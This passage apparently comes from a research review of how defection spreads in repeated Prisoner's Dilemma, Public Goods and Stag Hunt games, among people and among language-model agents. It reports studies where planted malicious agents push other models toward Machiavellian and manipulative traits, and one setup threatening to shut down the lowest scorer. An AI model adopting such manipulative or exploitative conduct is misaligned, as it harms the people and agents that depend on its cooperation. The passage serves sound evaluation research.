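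The students played only once and knew it, so they could not have been giving to protect a reputation or secure future cooperation. Even so, 22 of the 44 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen entered zero in every row of the table. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and gave less beyond that, and the remaining three followed other patterns. All the students had passed ten control questions about the payoffs, so their choices are less likely to reflect simple misunderstanding.

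Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others' average contribution exactly. The rest mostly gave somewhat less, and only 11.9 per cent of all conditional cooperators' entries were above the average. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this self-serving bias, together with the free riders, explains why contributions decline in almost all repeated public goods experiments.

The bias also matters for measuring spread, because it lowers contributions even without a defector. Suppose four players each give 20 tokens in the first round and 90 per cent of their groupmates' previous average in each later round. Their contributions fall from 20 to 18, 16.2 and 14.6. If a defector who gives nothing replaces one player, the other three players' contributions fall from 20 to 12, 7.2 and 4.3. By round 4, the defector accounts for about 10 tokens of the drop in each player's contribution,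 and the other 5 or so would have been lost anyway. If 30 per cent of people are free riders, about three in four randomly formed groups of four will contain at least one, so groups without a planted defector will often contain a free rider.

### Reciprocity in larger groups

Slower decline sounds like good news for large groups, but it also weakens the threat that is supposed to prevent defection. Take players who match the average, and suppose that one of them withholds a single token once. It gains 1 − r / N immediately. In the next round the others give one token less between them, and this shortfall then shrinks by the factor (N − 2) / (N − 1) each round. Over the rest of the game, the withheld token therefore costs the player

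(r / N) × δ / (1 − δ(N − 2) / (N − 1)).

Setting the loss equal to the gain gives the smallest δ at which a player gains nothing overall by withholding. The table compares this value with the δ needed if everyone permanently stops contributing after any defection. In both cases the multiplier r is 1.6, as in the four-player example.

| Players | Rounds until one permanent defector halves contributions | δ needed if players match the average | δ needed if any defection ends all contributions |
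|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 68 | 0.994 | 0.62 |

Matching the average deters defection in a group of a hundred only if the game is likely to last well over a hundred rounds. Permanent retaliation by the whole group works in much shorter games. Wolitzky notes that with this kind of threat there is no obvious reason why cooperation should be harder in larger groups, as long as everyone sees every action. However, a single mistake by any player ends cooperation for the whole group.

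In 1988, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson modelled this trade-off as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of n players. Reciprocators cooperate at first and continue only if enough of the others cooperated in the previous round, and more successful strategies become more common. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise the result as showing that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related.

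Reciprocity is difficult in groups because it depends on how many others must cooperate before a reciprocator does. Reciprocators who tolerate several defectors let them profit at their expense, while those who require everyone to cooperate benefit only in groups made up entirely of strict reciprocators. If 90 per cent of a population are strict reciprocators and groups form at random, a reciprocator playing in a pair has a 90 per cent chance of meeting another. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine groupmates are reciprocators is 39 per cent, and in a group of a hundred it is about 3 in 100,000. Strict reciprocators who start out rare therefore have almost no chance of benefiting from their strategy.

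Later models weaken this conclusion but don't overturn it. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* lets players vary their contributions continuously rather than give all or nothing, and finds that reciprocity then prevails from a much wider range of starting populations. But reciprocators can realistically spread among unconditional defectors only when the return per token is close to its maximum, which leaves hardly any dilemma. *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (2016) finds that modest relatedness is enough for strategies that require only a small fraction of the group to cooperate, while those that require nearly everyone to cooperate need high relatedness. All these models describe which strategies become common over generations, so they don't directly address what happens when a defector is planted in a ten-round experiment.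 People could, however, produce a similar process by copying the settings of successful agents.

Experiments with people also find more cooperation in pairs, with exceptions. In *Three is a crowd in iterated prisoner's dilemmas*, cooperation in pairs dipped at first and then rose above 80 per cent, but larger groups did not show this pattern. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, found the most cooperation in groups of two when the return per token was high, but when the return was low, groups of eight cooperated more than groups of four. At the same return per player, a token contributed in a group of eight produces twice as much in total as one contributed in a group of four, so researchers comparing group sizes have to choose whether to hold the return per player or the multiplier constant.

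If the problem with a pool is that nobody can retaliate against one person, adding a paired game should help. *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016) tested this with groups of 39 people on average. After each round of a Public Goods Game, participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their two neighbours on a ring. They cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the pool, and low contributors gave more in later rounds if both neighbours had defected against them. Defection in the paired game thus helped to maintain cooperation in the larger one. A study that counted only defections between neighbours would have recorded the spread of defection but not this benefit.

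### Defection among strangers

Playing in pairs does not stop defection from spreading if players constantly change partners and cannot recognise them. A player can then retaliate only against whoever comes next. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that the prospect of such retaliation can still sustain cooperation, even when players know only what happened in their own matches.

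In Kandori's contagion strategy, each player cooperates until they encounter a defection, then defects against every later partner. A defector's partner therefore starts defecting too, both spread defection to new partners in the next round, and the number of defectors can double each round. In a population of 1,000, defection takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone. It eventually comes back to the player who started it, which makes the initial defection unprofitable if players are patient enough (that is, if δ is high enough). Wolitzky explains that the patience required rises only slowly with the size of the population because defection spreads exponentially at first.

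Players may not carry out the threat to defect after meeting a defector. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, considers someone who meets a defector in the first round. At most one other player is defecting then, so the next partner will almost certainly cooperate. By cooperating too, this player could slow the contagion and keep more of the population cooperative for longer. Kandori's solution requires the sucker's payoff, which a player gets for cooperating with a defector, to be so low that nobody would risk it. In large populations, it has to be implausibly low.

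Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed this requirement by making the punishment milder. After each round, a public random signal sometimes triggers an amnesty, and all players return to cooperation. Ellison sets the chance of an amnesty so that a player who has seen no defection is just indifferent between cooperating and starting a contagion. Once a contagion has begun, infecting one more person adds less harm, because others would probably have infected that person anyway. Retaliating is then worth it for anyone who has met a defector. For example, if players would be indifferent without amnesties at δ = 0.9 and the actual δ is 0.99, an amnesty should follow about 9 per cent of rounds. Players can do without the public signal by treating the game as several games played in rotation, so that a defection affects only the rounds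 of its own game.

The Prisoner's Dilemma makes such retaliation unusually easy, because defecting also earns more in the current round. Pei contrasts it with a market in which buyers decide whether to trust sellers. A buyer cheated by one seller expects the next to be honest and would lose a good trade by refusing to buy. Buyers therefore have no reason to pass the punishment on, and simple contagion strategies cannot sustain honest trade. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, larger groups can strengthen the threat of retaliation. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, studied groups drawn at random from a fixed population. They found that, if players are patient enough, contagion strategies sustain cooperation more easily as the groups approach the size of the whole population. More players see a defection in a large group, so retaliation reaches everyone sooner.

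Ellison's amnesties make cooperation robust to occasional mistakes, but a planted agent that always defects starts a new contagion as soon as an amnesty ends the last one. Players who suspect that there are several such agents may see no point in returning to cooperation. Wolitzky describes a theorem that he proved with Takuo Sugaya for populations in which each player has a small, fixed chance of being a permanent defector. If the population is large enough, average payoffs in every equilibrium are close to what players would get if everyone defected, however patient the players are. This is because a selfish player who decides to always defect affects the population only as much as one more permanent defector would, which in a large population barely changes how others behave.

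Letting players recognise their partners helps because each player can then treat every relationship as a separate game and retaliate only against those who defected against it, as in the paired version of the four-player example. But if the same two players rarely meet, retaliation is again a weak threat because it comes too late to matter.

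## Experiments that put the same models in different games

If payoffs and the means of retaliation matter as the theory predicts, the same model should react differently to a defector in different games. Testing this takes at least four sets of runs, because the model must play each of two games both with a planted defector and with an ordinary agent in the defector's place. Suppose the planted defector raises the model's defection rate from 20 to 70 per cent in one game and from 60 to 80 per cent in another. The model defects more often in the second game with or without the planted defector, but defection spreads more in the first, where the rate rises by 50 percentage points rather than 20.

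Few experiments put the same models in different games and compare how defection spreads. Most studies that compare games count only how often agents defect, and most that plant a defector use a single game or average the results from several. Ilami and Heydari's study is a partial exception because they estimated, in six games, how agents react to the players they can see.

### How often models defect in each game

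The widest comparison of defection levels uses stories about AI risks. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of such risks into 1,535 scenarios, each built on one of six two-player games. In one scenario, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. GPT-5.1 matched a typical risk to about three different games, so the subject matter is similar from game to game. The model being tested reads a description of the four possible outcomes and makes a single choice.

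The score is the share of choices that lead to the highest combined payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, that means cooperating. These are the percentages for some of the 15 models:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 87 | 26 |
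| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 20 |
| Average of all 15 | 47 | 77 | 57 |

The Chicken column is not strictly comparable with the other two. In many Chicken scenarios, the combined payoff is just as high when only one player yields as when both do, so a player who refuses to yield can still score.

These figures don't measure spread, because the models decide only once, but they do show where a planted defector could have an effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 already defects in 92 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and hunts hare in about three quarters of the Stag Hunts, so its defection rate has little room to rise in either game. Llama 3.3's rate could rise a lot in all three games, while Gemini 3 Flash's could rise in the Stag Hunt but not much in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

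Affonso's comparison of 25 models in 38 games also finds large differences between types of game. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in the coordination games, which include two versions of the Stag Hunt, with coordination rates between 62 and 85 per cent. In a group of games about risk, which includes two versions of Chicken, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. This fits the prediction that players in Chicken will tend to yield, although the group also contains two games about sending signals and messages. Affonso reports how models respond to a partner's last move only for the cooperation games, so the study can't show whether a model that retaliates against defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma would yield to it in Chicken.

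These levels depend on more than the game's payoffs. Llama 3.3 cooperated in 84 per cent of Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma stories. It cooperated in fewer than a quarter of rounds in Affonso's repeated games, whatever the other player had just done. The options in those games had neutral labels such as J and F. Affonso's figure covers several games, and repetition may explain some of the difference, but a gap this large suggests that wording matters at least as much as the order of the payoffs.

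### Why models cooperate less in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in a shared pool

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, kept the stories similar and changed the game. Their framework, MoralSim, places two-player, repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game in three business situations. In the first, two partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings truthfully. In the second, two rival developers of language models can respect or violate their users' privacy. In the third, two makers of household cleaner choose between a safe formula and a cheaper, polluting one. Each game also has a neutral version with no moral content.

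Nine models played against an opponent that always cooperated and against one that always defected. In half the conditions, the simulation ended early if the agent's payoff fell below a threshold. Two games, four framings, two opponents and two survival rules made 32 conditions, and each ran with five random seeds. The experimenters gave the agents no explicit goal. The agents learned the opponent's action after every round and remembered the last three rounds.

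On average across both opponents, each of the nine models cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Public Goods Game. Backmann and colleagues propose two explanations for this difference.

The first is that the Public Goods Game allows partial cooperation. An agent that contributes half its tokens scores 0.5, whereas in a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma it can score only 0 or 1. Backmann and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by recounting the results so that only a full contribution counted as cooperation. GPT-4o's score fell markedly, so many of its contributions had been partial. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 hardly changed, because they mostly gave everything or nothing. Graded contributions may therefore explain much of the gap for GPT-4o, but not for the other two. The recount isn't decisive even for GPT-4o, because an agent that gives 15 of its 20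 tokens counts as a defector but might well have given all 20 if its only other choice had been to give none. A better test would allow only those two choices in the Public Goods Game.

The second explanation is that a Prisoner's Dilemma prompt has to spell out both actions and all their outcomes, which might make defection look like an accepted option. Backmann and colleagues proposed this hypothesis but did not vary the prompts to test it. Cobben and colleagues' results count against a strong version of it. Their prompts also spelled out every outcome, yet Llama 3.3 cooperated in 84 per cent of their Prisoner's Dilemmas and GPT-4o in 79 per cent. Backmann and colleagues had tested both models too. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by describing the outcomes of the Public Goods Game just as explicitly and measuring whether contributions fall.

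A third possibility is that defection simply paid better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the privacy story, two companies that respect privacy each get half of the new users, while a company that violates privacy alone gets 75 per cent. Defecting against a cooperator thus raises a player's payoff by half. In a Public Goods Game with two players, an endowment E and a multiplier r, each player ends with rE if both contribute everything, and a player who withholds everything ends with E + rE / 2. The proportional gain is

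1/r − 1/2,

which is below one half for every multiplier above 1. With a multiplier of 1.5, it is about 17 per cent. At least in the privacy story, then, the two games differ in how tempting defection is as well as in their form. To isolate the form of the game, an experimenter would have to match the temptation first.

### How models respond to an opponent that always defects

Because the opponents in MoralSim follow fixed rules, the results also contain information about spread. Backmann and colleagues report an alignment score, which measures how closely an agent's action matches the opponent's previous one. Half of the opponents always cooperate and half always defect, so an agent that takes no notice of its opponent scores 50 per cent on average. Let c be its cooperation rate against the cooperator and d its rate against the defector. It matches the cooperator at rate c and the defector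 at rate 1 − d, and its alignment is the average of the two. Rearranging gives

c − d = 2 × alignment − 1.

This difference shows how much less the agent cooperates with a defector than with a cooperator. Applied to the published averages, in percentage points, it gives:

| Model | Average cooperation, neutral version | Drop against a defector, neutral version | Average cooperation, moral stories | Drop against a defector, moral stories |
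|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | 53 | 56 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 29 | 68 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 27 | 49 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33 | −12 | 76 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | −2 | 15 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

The moral stories raised every model's cooperation, but their effect on the response to a defector varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 22 points more often in the moral stories and reacted to a defector as strongly as before. GPT-4o's cooperation more than tripled, while its reaction to a defector roughly halved. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B reacted to a defector only in the moral stories, because they cooperated so rarely in the neutral version that they had almost no cooperation to withdraw. Reporting only average cooperation would make the stories look beneficial for all six models and would not show that they made two of them more responsive to a defector.

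The most important limit of these estimates here is that they average the two games. They also compare a planted defector with a planted cooperator, so they include any effect of an unusually good partner as well as that of a bad one. The alignment score leaves out the first round.

Backmann and colleagues report separate results for the Public Goods Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma for four models in the household-cleaner story. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated much less with a constant defector in both games. DeepSeek-R1 followed the defector in the Public Goods Game but defected against everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The defector had more influence on it in the Public Goods Game, most likely because it was already not cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o stayed relatively cooperative in both games. Llama 3.3 was erratic in the Public Goods Game and cooperated little with any opponent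 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

This comparison does not test the difference between pairs and groups. MoralSim's pool has only two members, so an agent that withholds contributions in response to a defector hurts only that defector.

Backmann and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict the cooperation scores, and measured the importance of each feature of the experiment by how much worse the predictions became when they scrambled it. For Llama 3.3, the type of game accounted for 53 per cent of the total importance and the opponent for 9 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the game accounted for 28 per cent and the opponent for 37 per cent. These percentages measure how much each feature helped to predict the level of cooperation, and don't isolate whether the opponent mattered more in one game than in the other.

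Chen and colleagues tested newer models against planted defectors in larger populations, but only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played against its neighbours in a network, six on average. Groups of GLM-4.7 agents cooperated in 77.9 per cent of moves without planted agents and 65.4 per cent with them. Assuming again that the five planted agents never cooperated, the ordinary agents' cooperation fell by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 8 for GPT-5.5.

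The network makes it possible to estimate how much of this was retaliation against the planted agents, because five agents placed at random make up about 5 per cent of the ordinary agents' opponents. If the ordinary agents had never cooperated with them, cooperation would have fallen by about 5 points for GPT-5.5 and 4 for GLM-4.7. The remaining 3 and 5 points must then have come from ordinary agents defecting against one another. Some agents that had met a planted defector noted in their memory that cooperation in general felt unsafe, which would explain why they defected against other ordinary agents. But the estimate depends on these assumptions about the planted agents, and with only three random seeds, variation between runs could account for a few points.

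Chen and colleagues also planted agents in scenarios without payoffs, where the agents exchanged opinions. In a simulated election, the ordinary agents running on GPT-5.5 moved towards the planted agents' views by 2.7 points on seven-point scales, or 45 per cent of the scale's range. This shift can't be compared directly with an 8-point fall in cooperation, because it is measured from the answers given before any interaction and so includes whatever discussion would have produced without planted agents. In a financial-crisis scenario, the other agents shifted by 2.79 points when there was one planted agent and by 2.76 when there were ten. One planted agent may be enough to cause the shift, or the scenario itself may have caused most of it. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment is stronger evidence of influence because it has a comparison group that plays all five rounds without planted agents.

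### What a malicious player does to other agents' dispositions

Chang and colleagues come closest to the design with four sets of runs. They had the same four models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt for five rounds, with and without a malicious player. However, they used trait questionnaires, which measured changes in the neutral agent's disposition, not in how often it defected. Four of the twelve traits are anti-social: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, a belief that the ends justify the means, and a willingness to manipulate people to achieve goals. Six are pro-social and two concern attitudes to risk.

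The table below shows changes in the average of the four anti-social traits, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns are for groups with a malicious player where the experimenters intervened before every turn.

| Model | No malicious player | Malicious player | Difference | Malicious player, system prompt repeated | Malicious player, prompt and trait reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.11 | +0.35 | +0.25 | +0.42 | +0.10 |
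| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.34 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.08 | −0.07 | +0.01 | +0.09 | −0.16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Llama 3.3 changed most. Its agreeableness fell by 0.32 in groups with a malicious player and by 0.17 in groups without one. For DeepSeek-V3.2, more than half of the anti-social shift occurred without any malicious player. gpt-oss-120b's answers barely changed. None of its anti-social traits rose by more than 0.06, and four of its six pro-social traits rose slightly in both settings.

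The published changes pool the three games, and only the number of games played is reported separately for each. Of the 480 games without a malicious player, 240 were Prisoner's Dilemmas, 120 were Chicken and 120 were the Stag Hunt. In half of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, the prompt also told agents that the lowest scorer would be shut down and the winner would get a large bonus. A shift of 0.35 for Llama 3.3 could mean about the same change in all three games, or a change of 0.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.1 in the other two. The results therefore don't show whether Chicken, where yielding is the best reply to a defector, protected agents from a malicious player, or whether the shutdown threat caused the changes.

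The instructions may have made the games more alike. Every prompt stated that the player with the highest final score would win, and the system prompt described the agents as competitive players. If only finishing ahead matters, the relevant payoff is the difference between the two players' scores. A player who defects against a cooperator gains a lead of 5 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma (5 against 0), 5 in Chicken (7 against 2) and 3 in the Stag Hunt (3 against 0). If both make the same choice, neither gains on the other. By this measure, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken have identical payoffs, and defecting is the safer choice in all three games.

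A third player complicates this calculation, because two players who cooperate with each other can both outscore a defector. The agents chose a separate action for each opponent, so the neutral and benevolent players could have cooperated with each other and defected against the malicious one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that would have earned each of them 4 points a round and the malicious player 2, but they seldom managed it. The malicious player won 87 per cent of the games with a repeated system prompt when all three players ran on Llama 3.3, and 55 per cent when they ran on DeepSeek-V3.2.

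Chang and colleagues tried repeating the system prompt because models tend to attend to it less as a conversation grows. Repetition made the anti-social shift larger in all four models on average, and it turned Qwen2.5's decline into a rise. The repeated text described the agent as a competitive game player, so it may have reinforced the competition. This result doesn't show that repeating an instruction to cooperate would also backfire.

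The trait reminders worked better. Before the game, the experimenters identified the traits, most of them pro-social, for which an agent agreed with at least 85 per cent of the statements. They then added one or more of these statements to the system prompt before each turn, for example that people deserve kindness and respect. This removed the average anti-social shift in DeepSeek-V3.2 and cut Llama 3.3's from 0.35 to 0.10. But when the reminders came in only a quarter of turns, Llama 3.3's average shift was 0.38, no better than without any intervention.

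It is less clear that the reminders changed how the agents behaved. The statements came from the same collection as the test questions, so agents read that they held kind views and were then asked whether they held them. The game results changed much less than the questionnaire answers. With Llama 3.3, the malicious player won 86 per cent of games with the reminders and 87 per cent with the system prompt alone. With gpt-oss-120b, the neutral agent's share of wins fell from 41 to 20 per cent with the reminders, but it rose slightly for the other three models.

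### Whether agents that ignore others resist spread

An agent that doesn't respond to others won't start defecting in response to them, but many of the least responsive models defect already. In Affonso's cooperation games, GPT-5 Mini cooperated 10.5 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 2.8 per cent after a defection. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rates were 12.5 and 6.1 per cent. Such agents can still start the spread of defection among more responsive ones. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6 per cent of the time after cooperation and only 0.3 per cent after a defection, so it would almost certainly stop cooperating with either of those models. The gap between a model's two rates overstates the causal effect of a single defection, because the other player is often responding to the model's own defection.

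In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked for agents that cooperate whatever happens, using a game modelled on climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees all the contributions. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p. A player's fair share of the target is 2 units per round. The group benefits from reaching the target only when p is above one half.

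The lack of adaptation in the title refers mainly to how little the agents responded to this risk. Among groups of identical agents, four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also kept contributing at zero risk, when contributions achieve nothing. The stated goal affected contributions more than the risk did. At zero risk and with neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 0.3 units when told that only its own final payoff mattered, compared with 18 without that goal.

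The models did respond to their partners. Huynh and colleagues seated one agent with five scripted players that always paid nothing or always paid the maximum of 4. The average total contributions, out of 40 units, were:

| Model | With five copies of itself | With five players who pay nothing | With five players who pay the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
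| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The first three models paid much less when the others paid nothing, so by the measure used here defection spread to them. But they also paid less beside very generous partners, which imitation or reciprocity would not produce. Their behaviour fits the payoffs of a threshold game better, because a single agent's contribution makes no difference to the outcome when its partners pay nothing or are very generous. With five players paying nothing and one paying 2 units a round, the target becomes unreachable after the sixth round. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid an average of 13.6 units before its games reached that point and 0.2 afterwards. None of the models made the exact best reply, which was to pay nothing from the start, but an agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted has some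 reason to pay at first while it finds out how they play.

Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 did resist. When their partners contributed nothing, Qwen3-235B contributed more and Grok 4.20 contributed nearly its usual amount. This did not help, since both kept contributing after the target was out of reach, by 12.1 and 11.1 units on average. Qwen3-235B was also not a reliable cooperator. In groups made up only of Qwen3-235B agents, nearly all of them stopped contributing in the last round, and the groups almost never reached the target.

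Steady cooperation also leaves a group exposed to one member's failure. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target in all 60 games, across three levels of risk. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a member, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. The five Gemini agents typically contributed 20 units each, but Qwen3-235B contributed 18 and skipped the last round, which left the pool at 118, 2 units short of the target. With a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, this shortfall reduced what each Gemini agent could expect to keep from 20 units to 2. The Gemini agents kept contributing their fair share, so a measure of spread would show no effect, even though most groups failed. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents coped with the same replacement because they contributed slightly more than a fair share. Five of them contributing 20.9 units each, plus 18 from Qwen3-235B, bring the pool to about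 122.

Unresponsive agents may also lose out to others. Within a group, the player who contributes least expects to keep the most unless catastrophe is certain. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents tend to switch to a model that has earned more. When the population was a single group of six, this process favoured Qwen3-235B. At a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, the resulting groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when models were drawn at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, the steady Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at moderate and high risk. Whether steady cooperators survive this copying therefore depends partly on whom they compete with, even if no agent changes how it plays.

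## Memory and the length of play

An agent can respond to a past defection only if its prompt records it. Without a record of past rounds, the agent cannot retaliate or imitate, so a co-player's earlier defection cannot spread to it. It also cannot reward cooperation, which removes a selfish partner's reason to cooperate in a repeated game. Experimenters decide how many past rounds the prompt includes, and their choice affects how much agents cooperate and how long one defection influences them.

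### How a longer record prolongs one defection

Suppose an agent sees its partner's last m moves and defects if any of them was a defection. A partner who defects once and otherwise cooperates faces m rounds of retaliation, rather than the one round it would face under tit-for-tat. If both players follow this rule and m is at least two, they never return to cooperating, because by the time the original defection drops out of view, each player can see that the other has retaliated.

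An agent could instead cooperate with a probability equal to the share of its partner's last m moves that were cooperative. One defection lowers that probability by 1/m for m rounds, so it directly causes one retaliatory defection on average, whatever the value of m. But an agent with a longer record takes longer to forgive. After 80 rounds of defection, a partner has to cooperate for 40 rounds before an agent with an 80-round record cooperates half the time, while one round is enough for an agent with a two-round record.

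### Cooperation with records of different lengths

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds seven open-weight models could see, from 0 to 80. Two or three copies of a model played together for up to 500 rounds, with three runs per setting. In the prompt, the researchers told agents that the chance of another round was 99 per cent and asked them to maximise their long-run total.

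The four games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player Public Goods Game with a return of 0.5 per point, a Traveler's Dilemma and a Trust Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gains 2 more and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the Trust Game, one player's payoffs are ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the other's as in a Stag Hunt. Selfish players could sustain cooperation in all four games by threatening permanent retaliation against defection, provided the chance of another round is above 62.5 per cent, so 99 per cent is more than enough.

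Averaging the published cooperation rates of the seven models gives these percentages:

| Game | No past rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 43 | 98 | 88 | 87 |
| Public Goods Game | 14 | 78 | 63 | 51 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 31 | 74 | 59 | 39 |
| Trust Game | 4 | 58 | 40 | 23 |

On average, a little memory increases cooperation in every game, as the theory of reciprocity predicts, but more memory then reduces it. The effect differs greatly between models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five models cooperated almost without exception once they could see at least one past round. Most of the decline came from GPT-OSS-20B, whose cooperation rate fell from 92 per cent with two rounds of memory to 21 per cent with 80. With 80 rounds of memory, the larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in only 7 per cent of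 its moves in the Trust Game and 4 per cent in the Public Goods Game.

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as showing the "memory curse". The label covers declines of very different sizes, including one in which Mistral-7B's cooperation in the Trust Game fell only from 38 to 35 per cent. Longer records also made some results less predictable. The standard deviation of Llama 4 Scout's contributions to the public good between runs was 0.2 points with a two-round record and 24 points with an 80-round one, as one would expect if early moves had lasting effects.

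### What the agents wrote and what they had read

To find out why cooperation fell, Liu and colleagues counted words in about 378,000 of the explanations that agents wrote before choosing. In GPT-OSS-20B's explanations, words about cooperation fell from 35.6 per thousand with a two-round record to 15.3 with an 80-round one. Words about betrayal and risk also fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9. Liu and colleagues also compared the use of terms such as "future" and "forgive" with that of terms such as "exploit" and "pattern". The first group made up 50 per cent of the matched words in the settings that stayed cooperative and 34 per cent in the others.

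These counts can't show whether the reasoning caused the defection. Agents stuck in mutual defection have less cooperation to write about, and the word "mutual" was counted as cooperative even in "mutual defection". A training experiment provides somewhat stronger evidence. After fine-tuning on forward-looking explanations from the Public Goods Game, Mistral-7B cooperated at least 96 per cent of the time in all four games with an 80-round record. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Its partners were also copies of itself, so the experiment doesn't show how it would treat a persistent defector.

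Liu and colleagues tested the effect of past defections more directly in the Trust Game by keeping the prompt at 80 rounds but replacing the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Gemma 3's cooperation rose from 10 to 84 per cent, Llama 3.3's from 7 to 97 and GPT-OSS-20B's from 3 to 36. The length of the prompt alone therefore cannot explain the decline. Gemma and Llama 3.3 had cooperated only 51 per cent of the time when they saw only two real rounds, so a long record of cooperation raised their cooperation more than a short record did.

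Asking agents to choose without writing out their reasoning often reduced the decline too. With an 80-round record, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the Trust Game without written reasoning and in 7 per cent of rounds with it. Gemma 3 did the opposite in the Public Goods Game, where it contributed in 53 per cent of its moves with written reasoning and never without it.

### Mixing agents with short and long records

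When every agent's record grows at once, an experimenter cannot tell how much of the decline passes from one agent to another. Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring this in the three-player Public Goods Game, where they mixed agents that saw 2 rounds with agents that saw 80. The cooperation rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Three short | Two short, one long | One short, two long | Three long | Short agent beside two long | The two long agents |
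|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.5 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 50.7 | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 28.2 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 37.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.6 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 45.8 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.3 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The first four columns of figures are group averages, which include the long-memory agents' own defections. A better estimate of spread comes from comparing short-memory agents in two settings: with two long-memory partners, and in a group where every agent has a short memory. With long-memory partners, the short-memory agent's cooperation was lower by 9.7 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, 5.7 for Mistral and 0.6 for Gemma. It was 8.1 points higher for Llama 4 Scout and hardly changed for Llama 3.3.

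Most of the fall in group cooperation came from the long-memory agents, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a contagion of distrust. For GPT-OSS-20B, the group's average cooperation fell by 31.5 points when two long-memory agents joined. The short-memory agent's cooperation fell by 9.7 points, but it is one of three players, so this accounts for only 3.2 points of the group's fall.

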